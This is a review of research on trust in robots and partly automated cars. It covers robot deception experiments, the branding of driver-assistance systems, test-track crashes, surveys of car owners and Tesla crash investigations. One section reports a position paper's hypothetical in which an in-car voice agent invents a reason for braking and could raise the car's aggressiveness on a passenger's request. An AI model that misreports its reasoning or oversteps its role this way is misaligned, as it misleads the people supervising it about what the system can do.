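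Lee and See would call this trust low in specificity, because it spread from companionship during a search to advice about abstract puzzles. Manor and colleagues suggest using the effect in warehouses, where a robot arm could lean, gaze and gesture cheerfully at a worker to keep the worker's trust despite occasional errors. That might prevent disuse of a helpful machine, but it would encourage over-trust if the errors were dangerous.

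An apology can also restore some trust without improving performance. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 participants work with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. The robot delivered foam bricks in one task and gathered information about the remaining stock in the other. After a failure, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Reported trust fell sharply after the failure, and the apology recovered 44% of the loss in the delivery task and 38% in the information task. Most of the recovery was in answers to questions about interaction and communication. Trust in the robot's competence recovered only partly, so participants did not simply take the apology as proof that it would do better next time.

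### Deception that people notice

A robot can also lose people's trust while entertaining them. Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, programmed a robot arm to imitate Turkish ice cream vendors, who tease customers by pulling the cone away just as they reach for it. They recruited 91 people and reported results for 90, because an equipment failure lost one person's data. Each participant received an imitation cone twice, once in a plain handover and once after a series of tricks, in random order. The researchers told participants that the study was about handovers and did not mention deception.

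Participants found the teasing handover more pleasant and engaging, but they felt less safe and rated the robot as less reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent. The drops in perceived reliability and safety were about as large as the gain in pleasure, and all three were large by the usual statistical standards. Participants rated the teasing robot as slightly more competent than the plain one, but felt much less competent themselves.

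Perceived safety was about the same whether or not people managed to take the cone. Making the tricks up to four times as long did not significantly change any of the ratings. Overall, participants would not have paid more for ice cream from the teasing robot. Those who had the longest routine would have paid $9.87 on average, compared with $4.59 after a plain handover, but the answers varied so widely that the researchers advise caution.

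Participants' loss of trust in this study may have been well calibrated, since the arm really was unpredictable and they noticed. Someone who never discovers that a person is remotely controlling their home robot has no such reason to trust it less. Kim and colleagues also measured only first impressions, mainly through questionnaires, so the experiment cannot show whether people would rely on the robot less in a later task or get used to its tricks.

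Other experiments on deliberate deception have had similarly mixed results. *Deception in HRI and its Implications* (Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, 2025) reviewed 16 studies that met its criteria, found by searching two scientific databases in early 2024. The effects ranged from eroded trust to greater engagement and better performance under certain conditions. The review therefore supports neither the claim that deception generally destroys trust nor the claim that people generally tolerate it when it benefits them.

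The criteria used by Esposito and colleagues also limit how far their review applies to consumer products. They included only experiments in which researchers had deliberately programmed a behaviour and explicitly described it as deceptive. Studies also had to measure the reactions of the people who experienced the deception, which excluded research on imagined scenarios with other victims. These rules make the studies easier to compare, but they leave out machines that are merely faulty and those whose appearance unintentionally misleads people.

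## Experiments on cars, their names, displays and talking agents

A car can mislead people even if nobody designed it to. Drivers can get a false idea of what a car will do from its name and brochure, half an hour of smooth driving or a friendly character on the dashboard. People outside can get one from the lights on its bodywork.

### One system under two names

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, taught 90 people to use the same Level 2 system, telling half that it was called DriveAssist and the other half that it was called AutonoDrive. The car was a Cadillac with its badges covered. Its system, Super Cruise, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways while a camera checks that they are looking ahead. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity that American and Canadian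 motoring clubs support, sponsored the work.

Both groups received the same safety information, but with a different emphasis. The DriveAssist brochure showed a driver with their hands in their lap, close to the wheel, while the AutonoDrive brochure showed a smiling driver with their hands behind their head. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded energetic until he came to the system's limitations, which he read quickly in a flat voice. Some participants had a demonstration on the road instead. For AutonoDrive, the demonstrator raised his hands dramatically from the wheel and vouched for the system's reliability.

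After this training, 88 of the 90 participants knew that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. But in all eight situations the researchers described, such as a deer walking towards the lane, the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would avoid a collision by itself. Super Cruise is not a collision avoidance system. The AutonoDrive group was also more willing to eat or hold a phone while using it.

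A manufacturer could therefore truthfully report that its customers know they must pay attention, even if many of them also believe the car will save them when they don't.

Participants then drove about 31 miles on a quiet motorway. The AutonoDrive group had both hands away from the wheel for 88% of the analysed time, compared with 77% for the DriveAssist group, and both feet away from the pedals for 70%, compared with 54%. This suggests greater confidence but not necessarily over-trust, because the system allows drivers to do both.

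A better test came halfway through, when the car beeped, flashed a red light and handed back control without advance notice. Among AutonoDrive drivers, 23% took more than five seconds to take the wheel, compared with 6% of DriveAssist drivers. But the two groups did not differ significantly on the four-second limit that Singer and Jenness had chosen for a safe response. A researcher in the passenger seat also told slow drivers to take over, and some drivers may have been waiting for that instruction. Drivers who had seen the system demonstrated on the road were the least likely to respond within four seconds, although they rated their training as more useful than the video group did.

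Driving the car made some false beliefs more common. Before the drive, 27% of the DriveAssist group wrongly thought the car would slow down for a tight curve if they had set the speed too high, and afterwards 62% did. The two groups' answers about collisions also moved closer together, because the DriveAssist group had become more confident while the AutonoDrive group's answers hardly changed. After the drive, the groups differed significantly in only three of the eight situations.

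Nothing on that quiet road had tested these beliefs. Singer and Jenness compare their result with two experiments by Beggiato and colleagues on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. In the first, 51 people read an accurate, incomplete or false description of the system, and their beliefs became more accurate over three simulated drives. In the second, 15 people drove a real car ten times over two months and tended to forget limitations they had not encountered. Experience seems to correct a false belief only when something happens that contradicts it.

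The AAA Foundation experiment cannot isolate the effect of the name, because the pictures, wording and demonstrator's manner also differed between the groups. Afterwards, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. Singer and Jenness suggest that branding may influence people even when they recognise that it is misleading, but the drivers who overestimated the system could have been mainly the 58% who did not say this about the name. In surveys they cite that compare names directly, people expect more automation from a system called Autopilot than from rival systems, but surveys do not measure how people drive.

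### Hitting an obstacle in plain view

Drivers who have been given an accurate description of a car can still draw the wrong conclusion when it drives well. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied this in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. All six worked for Volvo Cars. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed more closely how the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments reacted.

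The 76 participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo on a track near Gothenburg. The car appeared to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat was controlling it. Beforehand, 16 participants received written instructions and 60 had classroom training. The researchers told all of them that they had to supervise the car and gave examples of things it could not handle, including objects in the lane. They also sent a reminder to anyone who looked away for too long or too often.

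For 30 minutes the Volvo smoothly followed another car at up to 70 km/h. Then the car in front suddenly left the lane, revealing either a rubbish bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. With this sample size, the true rate for similar drivers could plausibly be between 19% and 39%.

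Drivers had little time to hesitate. The object was about 60 metres away when it came back into view. At 70 km/h a car covers 19 metres a second, and if it brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 24 metres to stop. That leaves 36 metres, or a little under two seconds, in which to start braking. A driver who spends that time waiting for the car to brake, however carefully he is watching, can then avoid the object only by steering.

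*Great expectations*, by Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, helps to explain why someone might wait. It describes driving as continual prediction, in which the brain tries to reduce the difference between what it expects and what it senses. By this account, a driver in this experiment who expected the car to deal with the bag would not be alarmed to see it. He would be surprised only when the car failed to slow down.

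The drivers' later accounts partly support this. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 95% of those who crashed had expected the car to act, despite what the researchers had told them. But 74% of those who avoided the object had also expected it to act or had been unsure. The two groups differed more in whether they realised in time that they had to intervene. Of those who crashed, 77% said they had realised this too late or not at all.

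All the drivers who crashed reported high trust. But they rated their trust afterwards, so some may have inferred it from what they had just done, as the volunteers in the smoky corridor may have.

The drivers who crashed were looking at the object when they hit it, but 70% of them had paid little visual attention to the road earlier in the drive. High trust may have caused them both to look away from the road and to react late, or drivers who had watched the road less may have been slower to understand what they saw. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

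The result is a problem for driver monitoring. The 30 participants who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed at a similar rate to the 46 who did not have to. A sensor in the wheel, or a camera that checked only where drivers were looking at the time, would have classified some of those who crashed as attentive. Victor and colleagues conclude that a car should either not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that it needs an active one.

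None of the 76 participants drove the route by hand, so the experiment does not show how many would have hit the object without automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, compared manual and automated driving, using different hazards from this experiment. Drivers reacted significantly later when a Level 2 system was steering, and had less time left before a collision.

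Some drivers are mistaken about whether the system is on. In *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, researchers recorded groups talking during drives in a Tesla Model X. Eight groups (44%) discussed problems with the design of the automation, including confusion about whether Autopilot was on. When an experimenter asked one driver to switch it back on, the driver replied, "Oh, it's not on? I thought it was on."

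### Agents that speak for the car

NIO, Mercedes-Benz and MINI already offer cars with animated assistants, which mostly handle infotainment. Researchers have also tested characters that talk about the driving. *The Agent Is Not Your Driver* (Hardin, 2026) cites reviews of such experiments, which report that humanlike features make people trust the agent more and think the car more intelligent. One of the reviews also links these agents to over-reliance on automated driving functions, although a driver cannot tell from a face on the dashboard how well the car detects a stopped lorry. Similarly, in the experiment with the attentive robotic dog, friendly behaviour made students more willing to follow poor advice.

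Hardin's own argument is that in most designs the agent and the driving system are separate programs. When a passenger asks why the car braked, the agent may have no access to how the driving system made the decision. It can then only infer a reason from the car's behaviour, much as another passenger could, yet it answers as if it were the car. It also cannot tell the passenger how certain the driving system was.

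Suppose the car brakes because it has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, and the agent says, "I slowed down for the cyclist." The passenger now has false evidence that the car is good at spotting cyclists. If she is supervising a Level 2 car, she may watch less carefully the next time a cyclist appears. Danaher would call this superficial state deception, since the agent suggests an insight it lacks. Hardin fears that people will become dependent on such agents and feel betrayed if they discover the truth.

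*The Agent Is Not Your Driver* is a position paper without new data. Hardin points out that nobody has studied how people react to learning that the agent and the driving system are separate, so the harm he describes is a prediction.

Hardin cites an experiment relevant to one possible remedy, in which researchers replaced a single voice agent with two, one for the driving system and one for infotainment. They found no significant difference in trust, and Hardin infers that separating the agents probably won't be enough. But people might trust the car as much as before and still understand better what each agent knows, so researchers would also need to ask them what they think each agent knows.

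Hardin proposes a study in which some passengers learn during the drive how closely their agent is connected to the driving system. Researchers would measure their trust and sense of risk before and after, which would test whether people feel betrayed. To find out whether the agent's explanations had misled them, researchers would also have to ask what passengers thought the car could detect.

Connecting the agent directly to the driving system could make its explanations more accurate but would create a new danger. Hardin imagines a passenger complaining that the car is too cautious, and the agent responding by making it drive more aggressively. An agent could instead receive some of the driving system's explanations without any control over the driving, or be more honest about its limits.

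People may want such agents to have a limited role in driving. Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, asked 126 people, mostly in Germany, how much independence a car's assistant should have in 14 tasks. The scale ran from 0, where the user acts without help, to 4, where the system acts alone. The average for overtaking was 1.48, between letting the system make a suggestion and letting it act with the user's approval. A driver who has to approve overtaking needs to know whether the agent recommending it has any information about oncoming traffic.

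### External displays that signal falsely

A driverless car has no driver to nod or wave, so engineers are developing external human-machine interfaces (EHMIs), displays that use lights, text or symbols to signal to people outside. Most experiments on them involve pedestrians, but Liu, Sun and Tian (2025) studied human drivers in *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* They asked whether an automated car going straight should ever display the opposite of what it is about to do, if that would make the encounter safer for a driver turning left across its path. Such a display is deceptive even in the narrow sense that requires intent.

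Liu and colleagues first analysed 484 such encounters between vehicles, filmed from above at a junction in Shanghai. They treated each one as a game in which both drivers choose whether to go or yield. Each choice has a payoff, calculated from acceleration as a measure of risk and comfort. The probability that the left-turning driver goes is eᵍ / (eᵍ + eʸ), where g is the payoff for going and y the payoff for yielding. Equal payoffs give a probability of 50%, and an advantage of one unit for going raises it to 73%. The researchers fitted the payoffs to the drivers' observed behaviour. Their most accurate model, which assumed that the car going straight moved first, predicted 83.3% of the outcomes.

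They then added a display to the model and looked for encounters in which a false signal would lengthen the time between one vehicle passing the point where their paths crossed and the other reaching it. They found 40, or 8.3% of the total. In 28 of these, the automated car intended to go first but signalled that it would yield. A driver who waits anyway will brake harder than usual, because he thinks the other car is slowing down and will take longer to pass. In the other 12, the automated car intended to yield but signalled that it would go first. A driver who turns anyway will accelerate more and clear the junction sooner.

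Both tricks work only if drivers do the opposite of what the display invites. If a driver believes that the car will go first and waits, both cars stop and lose some time. But if he accepts a false offer to yield, he turns in front of a car that is not going to stop. The 28 cases include only drivers the model predicts would refuse the offer, and the model is wrong about one outcome in six. At that rate, four or five of the 28 would accept it.

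The benefit seems too small to justify this risk. In close encounters (intervals under three seconds), a false offer to yield increased the average interval from 2.12 to 2.23 seconds. The less dangerous trick increased it from 1.68 to 1.98 seconds. These figures were calculated, since none of the cars in Shanghai displayed anything.

Liu and colleagues also tested the displays on 24 drivers aged 21 to 27 in a virtual-reality simulator. Twelve of them did not know that the display might be false. Their average interval was 2.80 seconds without a display, 3.27 with a truthful one and 3.40 with one that signalled falsely when the model recommended it, so the truthful display alone achieved most of the improvement.

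The researchers point out that six of these twelve drivers had a longer interval with the sometimes false display (3.59 seconds) than with the truthful one (2.92 seconds). But if the group figures are simple averages, the other six must have had a shorter interval with the sometimes false display, at about 3.21 seconds compared with 3.62. Selecting the drivers who improved therefore does not show that the false signals helped them.

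The uninformed drivers apparently did not notice the false signals. They rated their trust at 8.3 out of 10 for the truthful display and 8.1 for the one that was sometimes false. The other twelve, whom the researchers had warned, rated even the truthful display at only 5.2. In that group, the two vehicles took longer to get through the junction with a display than without one. The warning did not make the encounters less safe, and with the truthful display the interval was longer than in the uninformed group. If cars signalled falsely in 8% of encounters and drivers found out, the truthful signals in the other 92% could therefore lose much of their value.

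Liu and colleagues conclude that cars should signal their intentions early and truthfully. Their calculations do not apply to pedestrians, who cannot change speed as a car can and would be in greater danger if they accepted a false offer.

### Short experiments and months of driving

In Beggiato's two-month study, drivers' trust and understanding changed most during the first few drives and settled after the fifth, or about three and a half hours of driving. The drivers in the AutonoDrive and Volvo experiments used the automation for about half an hour, so their opinions were probably still forming.

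Experimenters also have to make rare events happen on schedule. Every driver in the Volvo study met an obstacle after 30 minutes, whereas the commuter in the earlier example would usually go many months without an error. People in an experiment may also be more alert than a commuter because they suspect that the researchers have planned something. Drivers who have gone months without a problem may therefore react more slowly than those in the Volvo study did.

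The lack of real danger could have the opposite effect, because people who know they cannot be hurt in a simulator may rely on the automation more than they would on a real road. In *How Can I Trust You?*, 40 participants rated their trust in driving automation at 3.77 on average during a high-risk drive and 5.72 during a low-risk one. A simulator study cannot establish which effect is larger.

Earlier simulator studies had found that people responded later and swerved more sharply after a period of automated driving, but nobody knew how far this was true of real roads. *Automation Aftereffects*, by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, reports an intermediate step, a test-track study with 17 participants. Test tracks offer a real car and real motion, but the drivers still know they are taking part in a test.

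Time matters even more for external displays, because drivers can learn about them from each other. The uninformed drivers in the simulator trusted a sometimes false display for the few minutes they used it. If thousands of cars in a city used such displays, one widely shared video of a false offer to yield could reduce drivers' trust, as the researchers' warning did for the other twelve.

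## Surveys of what users believe

Surveys can measure what drivers believe after months with a system, which few experiments last long enough to do. They can also reach people who know a product only by its name.

### Five names and no other information

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American motor insurers, has asked drivers what they would expect of a system from its name alone. It surveyed 2,005 people in October and November 2018, according to Sumagaysay's *Study* (2019). IIHS's *Knowledge gap* (2019) explains that respondents were told the names of five Level 2 systems but not the makes of car, and that each person answered questions about two names picked at random. About 800 people therefore answered questions about each name.

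When asked about the name "Autopilot", 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. InsideEVs' *IIHS* gives figures of 33% for Nissan's ProPilot Assist and 27% for Cadillac's Super Cruise. Yet Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The names therefore led some people to overestimate the other systems and others to underestimate Super Cruise.

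Six percent of respondents thought it would be safe to take a nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems. Some people answer any survey carelessly, so the difference between the figures is probably more informative than either figure alone.

This survey measured first impressions, and its results are consistent with those of the naming experiment with DriveAssist and AutonoDrive. It does not show what people believe once they own the car.

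### Owners of three systems in 2022

*Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (IIHS, 2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users of Super Cruise, Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist, about 200 for each system. Among Super Cruise users, 53% said they were comfortable treating their vehicle as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users.

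With groups of 200, the 11-point gap between Super Cruise and Autopilot has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true gap could be very small. The gap between either of them and ProPILOT Assist is far too large to be due to chance.

A likely reason for this ranking is that Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, while the other two systems required hands on the wheel almost all the time. The names cannot explain it, because "Super Cruise" had worried IIHS much less than "Autopilot" in the earlier survey. Advertising is another possible reason, and IIHS points to television commercials in which Super Cruise drivers pat their laps and clap along to a song. In a survey of more than 1,000 transport professionals, financed by the brake maker Brembo, two-thirds thought advertising overstated what driver assistance can do (*Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety*,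 The Business Times, July 2026).

The owners also differed. Most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were men, while ProPILOT Assist owners were about evenly split between men and women. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, and Autopilot owners tended to be younger. People who want a car to drive for them may choose a system that seems to offer this, so a survey taken after the purchase can't separate the effect of the car from differences between buyers.

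Drivers can be comfortable treating a car as self-driving without quite believing that it is. Nearly all the participants in the AutonoDrive experiment knew they had to supervise, yet many still expected the car to save them. Some of the owners' answers, however, described their own experiences. About 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said the system had at some point switched off and would not restart, which happens when a driver keeps ignoring warnings. Some had confused this with a temporary pause.

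### Beliefs that do not follow the design

*Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey, which asked 1,260 owners of Tesla, General Motors (GM), Ford and Nissan or Infiniti vehicles what their systems allowed. The survey ran from August 2023 to March 2024. The table shows how many owners thought they could drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer, and how many said they never took both hands off the wheel.

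| System | Extended hands-free driving | Thought it allowed 30 seconds or more | Never drove hands-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | Not allowed | 45% | 19% |
| Ford BlueCruise | Allowed on some roads | 47% | 22% |
| GM Super Cruise | Allowed on some roads | 34% | 25% |
| Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | Not allowed | 38% | 33% |

Tesla and Ford owners gave almost the same answer, although the rules for their cars were opposite. Owners underestimated their systems as well as overestimating them, and 59% of GM owners and 46% of Ford owners wrongly thought their systems were not designed for extended hands-free driving. This surprised Mueller and colleagues because both companies advertise the feature heavily.

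Most owners of each make also believed that the car would keep helping to steer while they turned the wheel themselves. The Ford and Nissan systems did work this way, but in a Tesla, steering by hand switched off lane centering until the driver turned it back on. A Tesla owner who steers slightly away from a lorry and then relaxes his grip could therefore leave the car with nobody steering it.

The survey may understate the confusion. To check that people used such a system, the researchers showed them a picture of a dashboard and asked where it displayed, for example, whether the car was helping to steer. They excluded the 1,491 people who failed this test, and the same number passed. Some of those excluded had probably never used the system and wanted to get into the survey, but others may have been owners who could not read their own dashboards.

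### Stated trust and actual reliance

Mueller and colleagues also showed owners a video in which a car like their own came up behind a pickup whose trailer was swerving in and out of the next lane. In each group, between 79% and 89% said they would be comfortable with the system steering in that situation, but between 73% and 80% also said they would have both hands on the wheel. The answers about comfort, taken alone, would suggest much more over-trust than the answers about hands.

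Both answers are only what people said they would do. According to Beltrão and colleagues, propensity to trust can influence behaviour, but it is uncertain by how much.

IIHS also presented one result in a way that makes a small difference sound large. Its *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that owners whose systems allow manual steering were 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel near the swerving trailer. In the raw answers, about 5% of these owners said this, compared with about 10% of the others. Mueller suggests that drivers may be reluctant to steer if they have to switch the system back on each time. This is plausible, but again the owners had chosen their own cars.

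Owner surveys can also leave out people who don't use the system. Mueller and colleagues excluded 179 people who rarely or never used theirs, some of whom may have distrusted it. In each remaining group, between 85% and 92% would buy or lease a car with the system again. Such a sample can reveal misuse, but it will almost inevitably miss people who avoid using the system.

The survey did not cover Tesla's Full Self-Driving, but *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports interviews with people who used it. Many said they grew more comfortable as the car behaved consistently over repeated trips. One said they had driven "maybe a mile" of a 600-mile journey, and another felt nervous returning to manual driving. These accounts resemble the example of the invented commuter, whose confidence grew with every trouble-free trip, although interviews cannot show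 how common the pattern is. Participants still had to be ready to intervene, even as they grew more comfortable.

### Fear of driverless cars

People who have never used the technology are much warier. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults whether they would be comfortable riding in a driverless car. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 71% would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable, and 7% would be extremely or very comfortable. The motoring organisation AAA found in 2025 that 61% of drivers were nervous about riding in a self-driving vehicle and 13% would trust one, according to F&I and Showroom.

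Ignorance does not seem to be the main reason for low confidence in self-driving vehicles. Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2021) reported that most vehicle owners thought driver-assistance technology made their car fully self-driving. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), an online survey of 2,898 vehicle owners, suggests that people have since become better informed. In April 2026, 58% correctly identified full automation, up from 43% in 2024. But the company's confidence index stayed at 39 out of 100, and fewer than one in four people were comfortable riding in a self-driving vehicle.

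Respondents' trust also depended on the stakes. While 54% had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, only 31% would trust it that much with children. That is sensible, because a crash would do far more harm with children in the vehicle.

Fear of driverless cars counts as under-trust only if the cars are safer than people suppose, and none of these surveys compared opinions with crash rates. Some people may know a robotaxi's safety record and still refuse to ride because they set a high standard. In a Cox Automotive survey, 64% of those who had never taken a robotaxi said they would want an autonomous vehicle to be "significantly safer" than a human driver, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026).

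People who have ridden in a driverless car tend to have a better opinion of them. Pew found that 40% of people who had ridden in one would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who had not. Many of the riders were presumably less afraid to begin with. Cox's result is a little less affected by this problem because Cox asked riders whether they had changed their minds, and 83% said their perception had improved. Still, one smooth ride can raise trust without showing how safe the car is.

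Pew found that 5% of people had ridden in a self-driving vehicle, while Cox's survey, published eight months later in October, found that about one in five had. New robotaxi services are very unlikely to have quadrupled the number in that time. The surveys used different samples and perhaps different wording, and some respondents may have counted a ride in a friend's Tesla.

Between 2019 and 2025, American drivers' trust in automation to make a crash less likely rose for Level 2 cars, which a driver must supervise, and fell for driverless cars (Levels 4 and 5). This finding comes from AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), which draws on annual surveys of about 2,000 drivers, who first watched a video explaining the levels. By 2025, 81% were very or extremely concerned about malfunctions at Level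 5, compared with 47% at Level 2.

Drivers thus felt safest with systems that depend on their own attention, which proved to be an unreliable safeguard in the Volvo experiment. Still, 44% were very or extremely concerned about over-reliance at Level 2. That concern had declined since the surveys began, as had every other concern about Level 2 in the survey.

### Three stories about robots that deceive

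Few members of the public have any experience with social robots to report. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024) instead asked people to judge invented cases. The researchers recruited 507 participants through the online platform Prolific, kept 498 after excluding incomplete or irrelevant responses, and gave each person one of three short stories, modelled on Danaher's three types of deception. In the first, a robot tells an elderly woman that her dead husband is still alive. In the second, a robot housekeeper in a holiday rental secretly records the guests. In the third, a robot working in a shop says it is in pain while helping someone move a heavy object.

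Participants rated their approval from −100 to +100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100.

| Story | Average approval | Average deceptiveness | Said nobody but the robot deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about the husband | +22.7 | 62.4 | 79% |
| Secret recording | −74.6 | 78.3 | 20% |
| Feigned pain | −39.3 | 60.4 | 75% |

People considered the feigned pain about as deceptive as the outright lie but liked it much less. Those who defended the lie mostly said that it spared Maria's feelings or protected her from harm. Those who defended the feigned pain usually said that it helped the robot bond with its colleagues, which evidently persuaded fewer people. Because philosophers disagree about whether feigned pain is deceptive, the researchers had expected more participants to be unsure about it, but they found no significant difference.

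Each type of deception had only one story, however, so the ratings may reflect the robot's motive more than the type of deception. If the robot had lied to Maria to sell her something, approval would probably have been much lower. Participants may also have been judging other parts of the stories. When the researchers asked participants which behaviour they had in mind, only 60% to 72% explicitly named the intended one.

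The secret recording was the one case in which most people blamed someone besides the robot. By Rosero and colleagues' count, 111 of the roughly 161 people who read the story blamed the owner or manager of the property, and only 16 blamed the programmer or creator. Rosero and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people see this deception as coming more from the designers than from the robot. The blame on the owner or manager makes sense because the landlord in the story benefits from the camera. A company that secretly recorded people through a robot it had sold them might be blamed itself.

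### From invented cases to products people like

Participants in that study had little experience with robots (an average self-rating of 24.5 out of 100) and no reason to excuse the robots in the stories. Someone who has grown fond of a companion app may be more forgiving when it claims to have missed her. Even in person, people can both disapprove of a deception and enjoy it, as they did when the ice cream robot teased them. Rosero told AIhub that experiments with real or simulated robots would probably better show how people see such behaviour.

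Asking users of an assistant or companion app only whether they trust it would reveal little. Beltrão and colleagues use a nine-item questionnaire that measures four perceptions separately: how competent a system is, whether it acts in the user's interest, how risky it is, and whether laws or other safeguards protect the user. They tested it with 938 people who had watched videos about facial recognition or biometric payment, not with users of companion apps, but the distinction would be useful there too. A lonely user might doubt an app's facts but be sure that it means well, while someone who asks a voice assistant about medicines might accept every answer without ever wondering whether it means well. Both could have moderate average trust scores, though the first would be easier to manipulate with a message expressing hurt when they try to leave, and the second would be more likely to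 take the wrong dose.

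## Crash investigations and driving records

The owners in these surveys could only predict what they would do near a swerving trailer. After a real crash, investigators can use the car's stored data to establish whether and when the driver braked or steered. Video from the car's cameras may also show how long the danger was in view.

### A lorry across the road in Florida

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit the side of a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) describes a clear day and a dry road. The driver's last recorded action, less than two minutes before the crash, was to raise the car's set speed to 74 mph. He should have been able to see the lorry for at least seven seconds, but he did not brake or steer.

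At 74 mph, a car travels about 230 metres in seven seconds and needs about 70 metres to stop if it brakes hard. An attentive driver would therefore have had nearly five seconds to start braking.

The car's automatic emergency braking did not react either, because it braked only if both the camera and the radar detected a threat. The camera software recognised vehicles from images of their rear ends, and the radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla. A lorry seen from the side met neither condition. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers, and none said that its 2016 or earlier models could brake for crossing traffic.

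The manual told drivers to hold the wheel and to use Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could switch it on anywhere. The car checked their attention mainly by sensing small forces on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, it displayed a warning, chimed 15 seconds later, chimed more insistently after another 10 and began to slow down after 5 more. At 74 mph, a car whose driver ignored the warnings would travel about a kilometre between the first warning and starting to slow.

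The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates crashes but cannot order recalls, published its findings in 2017. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The board inferred from this that he relied on Autopilot too much and did not understand its limitations. It blamed the crash on the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, and named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design had let him stop paying attention for so long.

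The driver's belief is the least certain part of this explanation. His hands were off the wheel, but he may have known the risk and accepted it. Either way, his reliance on the car counts as over-trust.

NHTSA's own investigation examined whether the systems had performed as designed. It found that they had, and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. The NTSB could criticise the design itself because it was investigating what caused the crash. By 2024, NHTSA was asking much the same question as the NTSB had.

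### How 956 crashes became 467

In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas on Autopilot that had hit stopped emergency vehicles. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the investigation began with 11 crashes at scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones. The agency widened the inquiry in June 2022 and closed it on 25 April 2024, having reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use.

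NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes two sets of crashes. For 446 crashes between early 2018 and August 2022, investigators studied video, data logs and the cars' event data recorders in depth. For another 510, up to August 2023, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some of them. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires manufacturers to submit such accounts for certain crashes.

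The investigators then excluded 489 crashes, a little over half.

| Classification | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's front hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently switched off steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Excluded: other vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Excluded: too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Excluded: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
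| Excluded: Full Self-Driving Beta | 75 | 1 |
| Excluded: other reasons | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

It would therefore be wrong to attribute all 29 fatal crashes to Autopilot. But the 13 that remained are a minimum, because there was too little information to judge four others.

The accidental switch-offs were possible because Autopilot combines two functions, Autosteer and a cruise control that keeps the car's speed and distance. A firm enough tug on the wheel turned off Autosteer but left the cruise control running, so the car could keep its speed with nobody steering. Most of the Tesla owners whom Mueller and colleagues surveyed were mistaken about this. In 43 of the 55 crashes involving accidental switch-offs that investigators studied in depth, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

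The crashes on slippery roads are weaker evidence of over-trust because the car usually left the lane almost immediately after losing traction, and even an attentive driver might have been unable to control it. Using Autopilot in those conditions was still misuse, since Tesla advised against it.

### How long drivers could have seen the danger

For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA had enough data to measure how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The time was at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, between five and ten in 40, between two and five in 42, and less than two in 8. The hazard was visible for five seconds or more in 54% of these crashes.

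At 70 mph, a driver with five seconds' warning can wait about three seconds before braking hard and still stop in time. With two seconds' warning, they would have to brake almost immediately. NHTSA accepts that an attentive driver might not have avoided the fastest crashes, but argues that they could have made the crashes less severe.

Most drivers reacted late or not at all. In the 135 crashes for which the agency had data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78% did not steer or steered equally late.

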